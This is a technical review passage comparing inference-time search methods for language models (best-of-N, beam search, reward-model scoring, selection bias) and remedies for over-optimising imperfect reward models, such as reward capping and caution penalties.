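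This may not conflict with Snell and colleagues' finding that search helped most on fairly hard problems, because the two studies measured different things. Snell and colleagues measured the accuracy of one chosen answer, while Yu and colleagues measured coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any sampled solution is correct, even if the other 31 are wrong. On a hard problem, picking out the correct solution may be as difficult as finding it. Yu and colleagues' results therefore show that search discards correct solutions, but not that best-of-$N$ would give a user more correct answers.

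Coverage is the right measure when a reliable checker exists, such as a program that tests code or a proof verifier. Even if only one of 32 solutions is correct, the checker will find it, which makes independent sampling much more attractive.

### Different models and scorers favour different methods

In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the methods across many more models. They used instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, seven process reward models, and budgets from 4 to 256. They tested the methods on MATH-500 (the same 500 problems) and the much harder 2024 AIME.

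The scorer made a large difference. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, search guided by the Skywork or Qwen2.5-Math process reward models improved substantially as the budget grew. With Math-Shepherd or the RLHFlow models, search was sometimes worse than majority voting, which needs no scorer. Best-of-$N$ usually did better than search with these weaker scorers. One would expect this if scoring errors matter more when they affect every step than when they affect only the final choice.

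Liu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to training data. A process reward model learns from solutions that particular models wrote, and its scores may be less reliable for a different base model. One RLHFlow reward model favoured short solutions and led a search to a wrong answer, while another led the same base model to a longer, correct solution. This preference may come from the training data, in which solutions averaged 237 tokens for the first reward model and 333 for the second. Because reward models can favour different solution lengths, two searches with the same nominal budget can generate quite different amounts of text.

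The table shows which method worked best on MATH-500 for base models of different sizes. Easy problems are those the model solves more than 50% of the time, and hard problems are those it solves less than 10% of the time.

| Base model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7 billion parameters | best-of-N | beam search | beam search |
| 7 to 32 billion | separate searches | separate searches | beam search |
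| 72 billion | best-of-N | best-of-N | best-of-N |

"Separate searches" refers to diverse verifier tree search, which divides the budget among several small, independent beam searches. With a budget of 16 and four continuations per prefix, it runs four searches that each keep one prefix. If the scorer overrates one opening, the error can affect only one search, whereas in a single beam that opening's continuations could fill every place.

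Liu and colleagues suggest that large models reason well enough not to need a check after every step. Small models make more mistakes, so step-by-step selection can correct more of them. The scorer's ability relative to the model's may also matter, since a scorer with 7 billion parameters provides less useful guidance to a model ten times its size.

In one paper, a 1-billion-parameter model with the best strategy can beat a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. The larger model gave a single answer, so the comparison shows the value of extra attempts and a good scorer. It provides little evidence about whether search uses those attempts better than independent sampling does.

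### Models trained to reason at length

Most of these results come from models that write short, direct solutions. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are trained to write long chains of thought before they answer, often checking their work and changing direction. Search could help these models more, because a longer chain has more points at which to select a better continuation, or less, because the model may later correct its own mistakes. A scorer that drops every prefix with an error would discard solutions that the model was going to correct. A value function suits these models better in principle, because it can learn how often they recover from errors.

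There is less direct evidence. Liu and colleagues applied their best strategies to small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter version beat o1 on both benchmarks and DeepSeek-R1 itself on AIME, but again the larger models had only one attempt each.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) made a broader comparison, using over 30 billion tokens generated by eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters. No single strategy was best in every case across the four reasoning datasets. The reasoning models fell into two groups, which differed in how the quality of a reasoning chain varied with its length and the difficulty of the problem. The best strategy depended on the model's group, the problem's difficulty and the compute budget. This extends the main lesson from the earlier studies to newer models,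 though it doesn't establish that step-level search is the right choice for them.

### Judges on open-ended questions

Medical and scientific questions often have no single right answer to check against. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a general language model as a judge to guide beam search on 200 questions from each field. The base model wrote one line at a time, and the judge estimated from 0 to 100 how likely each unfinished answer was to become a good one. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the final answers against a list of criteria for each question. All the models ran with their thinking modes off.

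The table shows the grades, on a scale from 0 to 100, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge. It was the better of the two judges at every budget.

| Base model | Field | One response | 4 candidates, 1 kept | 8 candidates, 2 kept | 20 candidates, 5 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | science | 36.5 | 41.5 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | science | 55.1 | 45.7 | 49.1 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | medicine | 26.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 | 52.3 |
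| Llama 3.1 8B | medicine | 52.2 | 53.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 |

Larger budgets helped in every row, but for Llama on science questions, even 20 candidates per step did no better than a single ordinary response. Zhang and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but the search stopped after 30 lines, which may have cut off some long answers.

Best-of-$N$ was more dependable than beam search. It beat a single response in all 32 combinations of model, judge, field and budget, with an average gain of 7.8 points for four responses and 17.2 for 40. Beam search with four candidates scored on average 0.9 points below a single response across both judges, but with 20 candidates it gained 10.5 points. Comparing complete answers is apparently easier for a judge than predicting how an opening will turn out, as earlier results on prefix scoring would suggest.

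Both methods gave the judge the same criteria that the grader later used, which listed what a good answer should contain. A real system may lack such a list, and the gains could then be considerably smaller.

### Coverage of a token and coverage of a text

The experiments don't settle whether search has an advantage in principle. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for a search that ranks prefixes by log-probability and uses a reward model only to choose among finished texts. The search can't read the model's probabilities, so it draws $N$ next tokens from each kept prefix and estimates each token's probability by how often it appears.

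Let $a_t^*$ be the $t$-th token of the right response and $s_{t-1}^*$ the prefix before it. The token-level and sequence-level coverage coefficients are

$$C_t = \frac{1}{P(a_t^* \mid s_{t-1}^*)}, \qquad \bar C = C_1 C_2 \cdots C_L.$$

$C_t$ is the average number of draws needed to get the right token at position $t$, and $\bar C$ is the average number of complete responses needed to get the right response. If every right token has a probability of 0.8, each $C_t$ is 1.25, while $\bar C$ is about 9 for a response of 10 tokens and about 7,500 for one of 40 tokens. Known guarantees for best-of-$N$ require a number of samples that grows with $\bar C$, which can increase exponentially with length. A search works through the tokens one by one, so the number of samples it needs might depend on the largest $C_t$ instead.

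Plain beam search partly loses this advantage because it overestimates the probability of the rare tokens it draws. Suppose the right first token has a probability of 1/50, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over a huge number of wrong tokens. In 150 draws, the right token appears about three times, which gives an estimate of 0.02. Each wrong token drawn appears only once, but its estimate is 1/150, or about 0.0067, far above its true probability.

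Now suppose the right second token also has a probability of 1/50, while every wrong first token is followed by one of two equally likely tokens. The right two-token prefix gets an estimated probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. Each wrong one gets about 0.0067 × 0.5 = 0.0033, so the wrong prefixes push the right one out of the beam, even though its true probability is the highest. In general, the right prefix scores about $1/C^2$ and each wrong one about $1/(2N)$, so $N$ has to exceed roughly $C^2/2$ for the right prefix to rank higher. He and colleagues prove that with $N$ up to $C^2/16$ and a beam width between 2 and $N/2$, the search can lose the right response at least half the time.

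The proof assumes a vocabulary much larger than $C^4$, which in this example is 6.25 million, already well above the usual vocabulary size. But the mechanism only requires that the draws rarely repeat a wrong token.

### The confidence filter

The remedy is to discard tokens whose estimated probability is below a threshold, before ranking the rest. In their main theorem, the threshold is $(1 - 1/L)/C_t$, slightly less than the right token's true probability. For the two-token example this is 0.01, which removes the wrong tokens at 0.0067 and keeps the right one at 0.02. With this filter, the probability of losing the right response is at most

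$$L \exp\left(-\frac{N}{2 C_{\max} L^2}\right) + \frac{2 C_{\max}}{b} \exp\left(-\frac{\kappa^2 N}{48\, C_{\max}}\right),$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the largest $C_t$, $b$ is the beam width and $\kappa$ measures how clearly the model prefers the right response. The first term covers right tokens that the filter removes by accident, and the second covers right prefixes that the ranking drops. For a fixed length and $\kappa$, the required $N$ now grows almost in proportion to $C_{\max}$ instead of its square.

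A program can't compute this threshold without knowing the right token's probability, so the practical version keeps a token if its frequency is at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the highest frequency at that prefix.

Even when the right response is among the samples, an inaccurate reward model may not choose it. The overall bound therefore includes an error of $2\sqrt{\bar C \epsilon^2}$, where $\epsilon^2$ limits the reward model's average squared error on the base model's responses. Drawing more samples doesn't reduce this term, which still contains the sequence-level coefficient. With $\epsilon^2 = 0.01$ and the 40-token response above, the term is about 17, which makes the bound uninformative because rewards lie between 0 and 1. A second version of the method by He and colleagues avoids the term by returning the most probable finished text, which requires no reward model.

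### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem depends on a condition called prefix competitiveness. For every position $t$ and every other prefix $a_1, \dots, a_t$ of that length,

$$\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{P(a_i^* \mid s_{i-1}^*)}{P(a_i \mid s_{i-1})} \ge \kappa > 0.$$

Consider a competitor that differs from the right prefix only in its last token. All the earlier terms are zero, so the condition becomes

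$$P(a_t^* \mid s_{t-1}^*) \ge e^{\kappa t}\, P(a_t \mid s_{t-1}^*).$$

The right token must therefore be the most probable one at every position, so greedy decoding with known probabilities would find the right response without search. The requirement becomes stricter as the text grows. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the right token at position 40 must be about 55 times as probable as any alternative.

This condition excludes the problems for which search seems most useful, where a good solution begins with an unlikely step. It also treats only one particular text as right, so a differently worded solution with the same answer counts as a competing response. He and colleagues acknowledge that without a condition like this, ranking by probability can miss the right response no matter how many samples are drawn.

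The guarantee is still useful when a program can only draw samples, for instance through a service that returns text without probabilities. Estimating the most likely token at each position can take far fewer tokens than waiting for a complete response to come out right. In the 40-token example, independent sampling takes about 7,500 responses on average, or 300,000 tokens, to produce the right response. A program that instead draws 25 tokens at each position and keeps the most frequent one needs 1,000 tokens and gets all 40 positions right more than 98% of the time.

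But that program keeps only one prefix. In the bound, the beam width only divides the second term, so the theorem gives little reason to use a wide beam. The filter fixes a problem caused by keeping several prefixes. In the example with rare tokens, a width of 1 would usually keep the right token at both positions, because that token is drawn most often.

In a remark, He and colleagues describe a relaxed condition under which a wider beam matters more. With a width of $b$, a weaker form of the guarantee for the reward-based version holds even if up to $b - 1$ competitors at each position are more probable than the right prefix. Greedy decoding can fail in such cases. The right prefix must still rank among the top $b$ at every position, which is hard to check in advance for a real problem.

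### Tests of the filter

Most of the paper's experiments use a simulated language model with 100 tokens, in which the right response is by definition the most probable one. Filtered beam search had its largest advantage when a complete sample was right only 1% of the time. When right tokens had an average probability of about 0.8 and responses grew to 40 tokens, best-of-$N$ and majority voting quickly lost accuracy, while the beam searches largely kept theirs. These results illustrate the theorem under its own assumptions. The comparison doesn't include greedy decoding with known probabilities, which would have been right every time.

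In a test with a real model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, without instruction tuning, multiplied 500 pairs of 4 × 4 integer matrices at a temperature of 1.3, and a separate reward model chose among the finished answers. With a beam width of 2 and 12 draws per prefix, filtered search was right 38.8% of the time, compared with 37.2% for plain beam search, 33.2% for best-of-$N$ and 30.4% for majority voting. All four methods used between 16,200 and 18,600 token draws. The standard error of each score is about 2 points, so filtered search's 1.6-point lead over plain beam search could easily be due to chance.

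The high temperature may also have favoured search, because it adds noise to complete samples and a search that prefers frequent tokens removes some of that noise. Greedy decoding would have been a useful comparison too.

He and colleagues then varied the beam width and the strength of the filter, still with 12 draws per prefix.

| Beam width | No filter | $\gamma = 0.15$ | $\gamma = 0.3$ | $\gamma = 0.6$ |
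|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.2% | 37.8% | 38.8% | 31.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 51.2% | 47.2% | 37.4% |
| 8 | 53.6% | 55.0% | 48.0% | 36.4% |

The filter setting that worked best at a beam width of 2 was worse than no filter at widths of 4 and 8. Widening the beam helped much more than filtering did, although a width of 8 requires about four times as many draws as a width of 2. The table doesn't show how best-of-$N$ would have done with that many draws.

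Someone running the model on their own hardware gets the probabilities of all next tokens from a single evaluation, so those 12 draws from the same prefix take little more compute than one, and the probabilities don't need to be estimated. A service that returns only text may require a separate request for each draw.

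## What happens when search exploits errors in the score?

Every scorer makes errors, and search picks overrated candidates more often than random selection would. This happens because search keeps the candidates with the highest scores, and a score can be high because the text is good or because the scorer overrates it.

### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose ten responses are equally good, and a scorer rates each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten scores will be about 1.54 too high on average, because the search picks the response whose error raises its score the most. This excess, which statisticians call selection bias, averages 2.51 with 100 responses and 3.24 with 1,000.

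Selection bias makes the winner's score a poor estimate of its quality, but doesn't necessarily make the winner a bad choice. In this example, all the responses are equally good, so the user is no worse off with the winner than with any other response.

### A proposed limit on the number of candidates

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) argue in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* that selection bias sets a maximum useful size for a search. In their model, exactly one of $n$ candidates is right, and its quality is $\Delta$ higher than that of the $n-1$ wrong ones. The scorer adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each candidate's quality.

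The score of the right candidate is a single draw, so on average it equals the candidate's quality. The best wrong candidate has the highest of $n-1$ draws, and its score is too high by about

$$B = \sigma \sqrt{2 \log(n-1)}.$$

Setting this bias equal to the quality gap $\Delta$ and solving for $n$ gives the proposed limit,

$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Dalal and colleagues expect search to improve quality up to $\hat n$ candidates and reduce it beyond that. Their beam search samples $k$ continuations for each of $k$ prefixes, which gives $n = k^2$ candidates, so the largest useful beam width $k$ is $\sqrt{\hat n}$, rounded down.

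| $\Delta/\sigma$ | Proposed limit $\hat n$ | Largest useful beam width | Limit with the exact bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 | about 5 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 | about 28 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 | about 450 |

The last column replaces the formula for $B$ with the exact average of the highest of $n-1$ normal errors. The formula is accurate only for very large pools. With 15 wrong candidates, it gives a bias of $2.33\sigma$, while the exact value is $1.74\sigma$. The paper also contains a closer approximation, which gives $1.77\sigma$, but derives the limit from the rougher one.

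With either version, the limit rises steeply as the scorer improves. Reducing the noise by a third raises $\Delta/\sigma$ from 2 to 3 and the proposed limit from 8 candidates to 91. Dalal and colleagues therefore recommend improving the scorer before widening the beam.

They also prove an upper bound on the probability that some wrong candidate outscores the right one, which applies as long as $B$ is smaller than $\Delta$:

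$$\left(1 + \frac{(\Delta - B)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

The bound is loose. With $\Delta/\sigma = 3$ and 16 candidates, it allows a probability of up to 82%, or 57% with the closer approximation of $B$, while the actual probability in the model is about 13%.

### Does the limit follow from the model?

The argument compares the score of the best wrong candidate with that of the right one, but a user wants to know whether picking the top score works better than taking a single response. If the scores are pure noise, so that $\Delta = 0$, picking the top one is the same as picking at random, and the accuracy is exactly that of a single response. Yet the formula gives a limit of 2, which implies that three or more candidates do harm.

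If the errors are independent and come from the same distribution, normal or not, picking the highest-scoring candidate is never worse on average than picking at random from the same pool. Take any two candidates of different quality. For every combination of errors that gives the worse one the highest score, swapping their two errors produces an equally likely combination that gives the better one the highest score. The better candidate is therefore at least as likely to be chosen.

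When $\Delta/\sigma = 3$, the proposed limit is 91 candidates. Even with that many, the right one has the highest score about 69% of the time, compared with 1% for a random pick.

The assumption of exactly one right candidate also leaves out the main benefit of a larger pool, which is that it usually contains more right answers. Suppose each response is right 40% of the time and $\Delta/\sigma = 1$, which puts the proposed limit at 2.6 candidates. The highest-scoring response is then right 64% of the time with 4 candidates, 80% with 16 and 90% with 100. Accuracy keeps rising as the pool grows because, when the errors are normally distributed with equal spread, a higher score always makes a response more likely to be right.

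Dalal and colleagues partly recognise this. They call their limit conservative because real pools may contain several right candidates and a beam keeps more than one. But the paper's title and main prediction claim that pools above the limit are harmful, and a conservative limit can't show that because it only identifies pool sizes that are safe.

### Errors that do make search worse

More candidates do harm only when the scorer's errors are of a different kind, usually small but occasionally huge. Such errors are called heavy-tailed. Suppose one response in 1,000 triggers a fault that gives it an enormous score, whatever its quality. A pool of 10 contains such a response 1% of the time, and a pool of 1,000 contains one 63% of the time. When the pool contains one, it wins, and it is effectively a random response because the fault is unrelated to quality. Accuracy therefore rises at first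 as the pool grows, then falls back towards that of a single response.

If good and bad texts are equally likely to trigger heavy-tailed errors in the score, those errors can cancel the benefit of selection but can't push accuracy below that of a single response. The result is much worse if only bad texts trigger the errors, because selecting from a large pool will then nearly always return a bad text. A reward model that overrates a certain kind of flattery or a confident but wrong argument has this kind of systematic error.

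Scoring each candidate separately, as Dalal and colleagues do, does not prevent systematic errors. A scorer biased toward long answers will overrate every long answer in the pool.

### Perplexity and a process reward model compared

Dalal and colleagues tested their account on MR-BEN, a benchmark of 5,975 questions from ten subjects that include mathematics, medicine and logic. Three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters wrote solutions one step at a time, up to 24 steps, at a temperature of 0.7. One set of searches selected for low perplexity under the model that wrote the solutions, and the other used Math-Shepherd, a process reward model that estimates whether the latest step is correct. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over subjects and three runs.

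| Model | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral 7B | perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | process reward | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | process reward | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | process reward | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

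The choice of scorer clearly mattered more than the width, but the losses under perplexity, 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral, could be due to chance. The standard errors at width 4 are 3.4 and 2.7 points. A subject-by-subject comparison would be more precise, since every width used the same questions.

If the drops are real, they are evidence against the model of equal, independent noise, because accuracy can't fall below the single-response level under that model. Perplexity probably has systematic errors, because repetitive text scores well. The program also computed perplexity over the prompt and all the steps so far. Continuations of the same prefix therefore shared most of their score, so their errors weren't independent.

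The experiment doesn't test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues never measured $\Delta$ or $\sigma$, which they say are not directly observable. They inferred that the largest useful width was 1 for perplexity because search with perplexity didn't help, and at least 4 for the process reward model because search with it helped up to the largest width tried. Almost any pattern of results would have been consistent with some value of $\Delta/\sigma$. They point out that one could estimate the ratio from the scores of right and wrong candidates on questions with known answers. Estimating it first and then predicting the best width would test the formula. That test would also require wider beams, which were too slow to run here, since one subject took about a week on a single graphics processor at width 4.

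The paper also examines individual failures on high-school biology, where Mistral scored 63.0% alone and 59.7% with a perplexity-guided beam of width 4. In one case, the search dropped a path to the right answer because it scored 0.009 lower than a path to a wrong one. In 25 cases where the single response was right and the search was wrong, the search's answer consistently had lower perplexity. This is weak evidence that the scorer is harmful, because a search for low perplexity will find answers with lower perplexity whether they are right or wrong.

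The top two candidates' scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44.3% of the 2,770 selections. Dalal and colleagues suggest running a small trial to check these margins and whether a width of 2 beats a width of 1. Narrow margins can mean that the scorer can't separate good candidates from bad ones, but they also occur when the candidates are equally good.

### How hard a search pushes on the score

Different procedures exploit a scorer's errors to different degrees. For best-of-$N$, the KL divergence from the base model has a simple formula. Let $u$ be the fraction of the base model's responses that score lower than a given response. Best-of-$N$ multiplies that response's probability by $N u^{N-1}$, which is close to $N$ for the very best responses and close to zero for average ones when $N$ is large. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that win. Since the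 average of $\log u$ for the highest of $N$ draws is $-1/N$, the result is

$$D = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This is about 0.64 for $N = 4$, 1.84 for 16, 3.17 for 64 and 5.24 for 512. The formula doesn't depend on the prompt, the model or the scorer, but it is an upper bound if some responses have equal scores.

Selecting repeatedly can shift the output much further from the model's original distribution than selecting once. For example, a chunk search that keeps one prefix and samples 16 continuations in each of ten rounds generates as much text as best-of-16. But each round is itself a best-of-16 selection, so the total divergence can reach 18.4 instead of 1.84. Best-of-16 makes a response at most 16 times as likely as before, while ten rounds can make it up to $16^{10}$, or about a trillion, times as likely. This helps when the scorer is accurate, but with a poor scorer the search can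 reach flawed texts that best-of-16 would almost never draw.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

The resulting failure is usually called reward hacking or over-optimisation. Dalal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues, which found that best-of-$N$ with an imperfect reward model reduces true performance once $N$ passes a critical value. Over-optimisation may also explain why the searches by Snell and colleagues got worse on easy problems, and why wide beams made a preference-tuned model's summaries longer and worse.

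*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. The researchers drew up to 512 responses per question from Llama 3.2 3B and used OASST, a general reward model, to choose among them. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at $N = 512$. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Equal, independent errors could explain the BigBench-Hard result only if Llama alone was right no more than 1.7% of the time, so a systematic error is more likely.

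Selection can still improve accuracy when it over-optimises the reward. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, tested best-of-$N$ with Llama 3.1 8B and a stronger reward model on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. As $N$ rose to 48, the reward kept increasing while accuracy peaked and then declined. In their main test, best-of-64 still answered 52.5% of questions correctly, compared with 44.1% for a single response.

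They also found that, with a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, reward-guided token selection (ARGS) lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 39.5% to 37.3%, while best-of-64 with the same reward model raised it to 44.2%. ARGS applies the reward model to unfinished text at every token, so it optimizes the reward model's score more strongly and relies on less dependable scores.

In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ARGS with increasing weight on the reward. Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF at weights of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and GPT-4 compared 300 of the answers at each weight with the model's unsteered answers. There was no sign of over-optimisation at a weight of 0.5. At higher weights the average reward rose, but GPT-4 preferred the unsteered answer in more than 60% of comparisons.

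They distinguish over-optimisation from over-steering, in which a very large weight produces degenerate text and the reward also falls. The falling reward makes over-steering easy to notice. Detecting over-optimisation requires a judge that the search didn't use.

A second reward model can serve as that judge, but reward models often rank responses differently. Wang and colleagues had three of them rank ten Qwen3 responses to each of 300 prompts. UltraRM and a Skywork model built on Qwen ordered 40.3% of the pairs of responses differently, and they ranked the same response first for only 19.7% of the prompts, compared with 10% expected by chance. UltraRM and a Skywork model built on Llama ordered fewer pairs differently, 31.0%. Best-of-ten would therefore usually return a different answer depending on which of these models scored the responses.

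The same problem affects translation. If minimum Bayes risk decoding uses a learned metric such as COMET as its utility, that metric tends to overstate the improvement, because the procedure chose translations that score highly on it. Human ratings or an unrelated metric measure the improvement more fairly.

### Capping the reward

One remedy is to cap the reward, so that an enormous score caused by an error has no more influence than an ordinary high score. If rewards lie between 0 and $B$, the tilted distribution makes no response more than $e^{B/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the base model, so its KL divergence from the base model is at most $B/\beta$.

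In the ARGS experiment, Wang and colleagues capped the reward for each candidate token at 5 or at 2. Both caps lowered the average reward and raised the share of wins and ties at high weights. With the cap at 2, the researchers saw no over-optimisation even at the highest weight.

The theory supports this result only indirectly, because the bound applies to one reward for a complete response, while ARGS adds a reward at every token. With a cap of 2 and a weight of 2, the limit is 4 per token, or 512 for a 128-token response, which rules out almost nothing. The proof also requires a lower limit on rewards, but the experiment capped only high ones.

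A cap also removes useful distinctions. With a cap of 5, responses with rewards of 6 and 9 score the same, although the second may be better. On prompts from Reddit, capping raised the average reward of ARGS slightly, from 3.26 to 3.29. For controlled decoding, it lowered the average reward from 3.10 to 2.96, which is about the same as the reward without steering.

Wang and colleagues replace the hard cap with an S-shaped curve,

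$$\tilde r = \frac{B}{1 + e^{-\alpha (r - m)}},$$

where $m$ is a threshold that depends on the prompt and $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. With $B = 10$, $\alpha = 2$ and $m = 3$, rewards of 1, 3 and 5 become 0.2, 5 and 9.8. The curve exaggerates differences near the threshold and flattens those far from it.

The argument for exaggerating rewards is that a KL penalty preserves the base model's biases. Suppose the base model gives a slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and a user values them at 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, using those values as rewards raises the neutral answer's probability to only 23%, while using rewards of 0 and 3 raises it to 69%. Wang and colleagues prove that when rewards are capped at $B$, the user is best served by a reward of $B$ for every response whose value to the user is above a threshold and 0 for every response below it. The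 best threshold is the average value to the user of the steered model's responses. The S-shaped curve is a softer version of this rule.

Across six tests, GPT-4 rated the output with reshaped rewards as at least as good as the output with ordinary rewards in 66.8% of comparisons on average. This figure counts ties as wins for the new method, so it overstates the method's lead. The proof shows how to overcome bias in the base model, but it treats the learned reward as the user's true preference, so only the cap protects against bias in the scorer.

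### Penalising unfamiliar responses

A cap applies to all high rewards alike. Another remedy, called pessimism, lowers the score of responses on which the reward model is likely to be wrong. Yu and colleagues call their version caution.

Their method measures how familiar a response is. The base model writes ordinary responses to a set of prompts, and a small network learns to predict what the reward model's internal layers compute when it reads them. The prediction is accurate for responses like those in training and poor for unusual ones. The method then subtracts the prediction error $a(y)$ from the reward:

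$$r_{\text{cautious}}(y) = r(y) - \lambda\, a(y).$$

For example, with $\lambda = 0.5$, a response with a reward of 2.5 and an error of 3 scores 1.0, while one with a reward of 1.8 and an error of 0.5 scores 1.55. The cautious rule therefore chooses the second response, whereas best-of-$N$ would choose the first. The cautious rule adds about as much computation as the reward model itself needs.

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K prompts and tested it on three benchmarks. Each table cell gives the highest accuracy at any $N$, followed by the accuracy at $N = 512$.

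| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward and caution | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Caution only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution greatly reduced the damage from large pools. But on the two benchmarks that the predictor hadn't seen, ignoring the reward worked best. This suggests that the reward model was misleading on those tasks, and that choosing a typical response is a good rule when the scorer is bad. The results don't show how much caution would help with a good scorer, since an unusual answer with a high score might then sometimes be the best one.

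The strength of the penalty needs tuning too. A separate test on GSM8K varied it from 0 (reward only) to 1 (caution only). Accuracy at $N = 512$ was 71.2% with a strength of 0, 76.0% with 0.4, 81.0% with 0.8 and 79.8% with 1. Predicting the features of a random network, the usual technique in reinforcement learning, reached only 74.9% at its best setting. The reward model's own features probably work better because they reflect what that model has learned to detect.

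### Stronger penalties than KL

The tilted distribution already includes a penalty on KL divergence from the base model, but this penalty can be a weak defence against rare, badly overrated texts. Suppose a flawed response has a base probability of one in a million, and steering raises it to 10%. The KL divergence is then only about 1.06, less than that of best-of-16, so a moderately high reward is enough to outweigh the penalty. The chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability over the base model's responses, is about 10,000.

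*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) describes how a KL penalty leads to weights that grow exponentially with the reward, while a chi-squared penalty leads to weights that grow linearly. For two responses with rewards of 0.5 and 1, and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential rule multiplies the relative probability of the higher-reward response by 148. The paper's simple linear form multiplies it by 2. The linear rule is much less affected by errors in the score, but it also gains much less when the score is right.

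Their own method chooses between the two for each prompt. They scale the rewards so that the maximum is 1 and model the probability that a response comes within $u$ of the maximum as $u^{1/\kappa}$. When $\kappa = 0.5$, only 1% of responses come within 0.1 of the top, and when $\kappa = 2$, 32% do. They estimate $\kappa$ from the sampled rewards with the Hill estimator. When top scores are rare, the method selects aggressively, like best-of-$N$. When they are common, the scorer's errors may decide which of many high-scoring responses wins, so the method moves towards the linear rule.

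Hsu and colleagues call the second situation heavy-tailed, referring to the distribution of scores, whereas the faults described earlier were heavy tails in the scorer's errors. Either can occur without the other. Many responses may score near the maximum because the prompt is easy and most of them are good, and a single badly overrated response may stand out from a pool of low scores. Hsu and colleagues report better results than fixed rules in mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, but the shape of the scores is only a rough indication of how far to trust them.

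### Is best-of-N a suboptimal method?

In 2025, Huang and colleagues argued that best-of-$N$ is suboptimal in principle and proposed a version with a chi-squared penalty. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Both papers prove their results, but they measure different things. Block co-wrote both papers, so he is partly revising the terms of his own result.

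Huang and colleagues measure the average true reward of the chosen response and assume the reward model has a small squared error on the base model's responses. Sriraman and Block measure the win rate, which is how often the chosen response beats an ordinary response from the base model. They measure the reward model's quality by $\varepsilon$, the fraction of pairs of ordinary responses that it ranks wrongly. They argue that these measures fit practice better, since developers train reward models on comparisons and often evaluate outputs the same way. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the squared error but not which response best-of-$N$ chooses.

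Apart from constants and logarithms, they show that best-of-$N$ falls short of any chosen target policy's win rate by at most

$$N \varepsilon + E_N,$$

where $E_N$ is the part of the target's probability that exceeds $N$ times the base model's probability. The first term grows with $N$ because best-of-$N$ can make a misjudged response up to $N$ times as common. The second shrinks because a larger pool is more likely to contain what the target would have produced.

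Suppose the target always draws from the best 5% of the base model's responses, which makes each of them 20 times as likely. Then $E_N$ is $1 - N/20$ up to $N = 20$ and zero after that. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5%, the sum is 0.55 for $N = 10$, 0.10 for $N = 20$ and 0.50 for $N = 100$. Sriraman and Block also prove that no other way of selecting from samples can guarantee a substantially better result. So best-of-$N$ is close to optimal for win rate, but only if $N$ is chosen well.

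The guarantee requires a more accurate reward model than many systems have. UltraRM and the Llama-based Skywork model ranked 31.0% of pairs differently, so at least one of them must be wrong on 15% or more, whatever the true preferences are. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the first term exceeds 1 for $N \geq 7$, and the bound rules nothing out. Best-of-$N$ may still work well in that range, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

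Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random from the top $1/M$ of the samples, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, to remove the harm from large pools. With 1,000 samples and $M = 10$, the program picks one of the 100 highest-scoring samples. No response becomes much more than $M$ times as likely as it was under the original model, so drawing more samples no longer increases over-optimisation. The drawback is that $M$ is a second setting that needs tuning, just as $N$ did. The researchers expect ordinary best-of-$N$ to remain more common.

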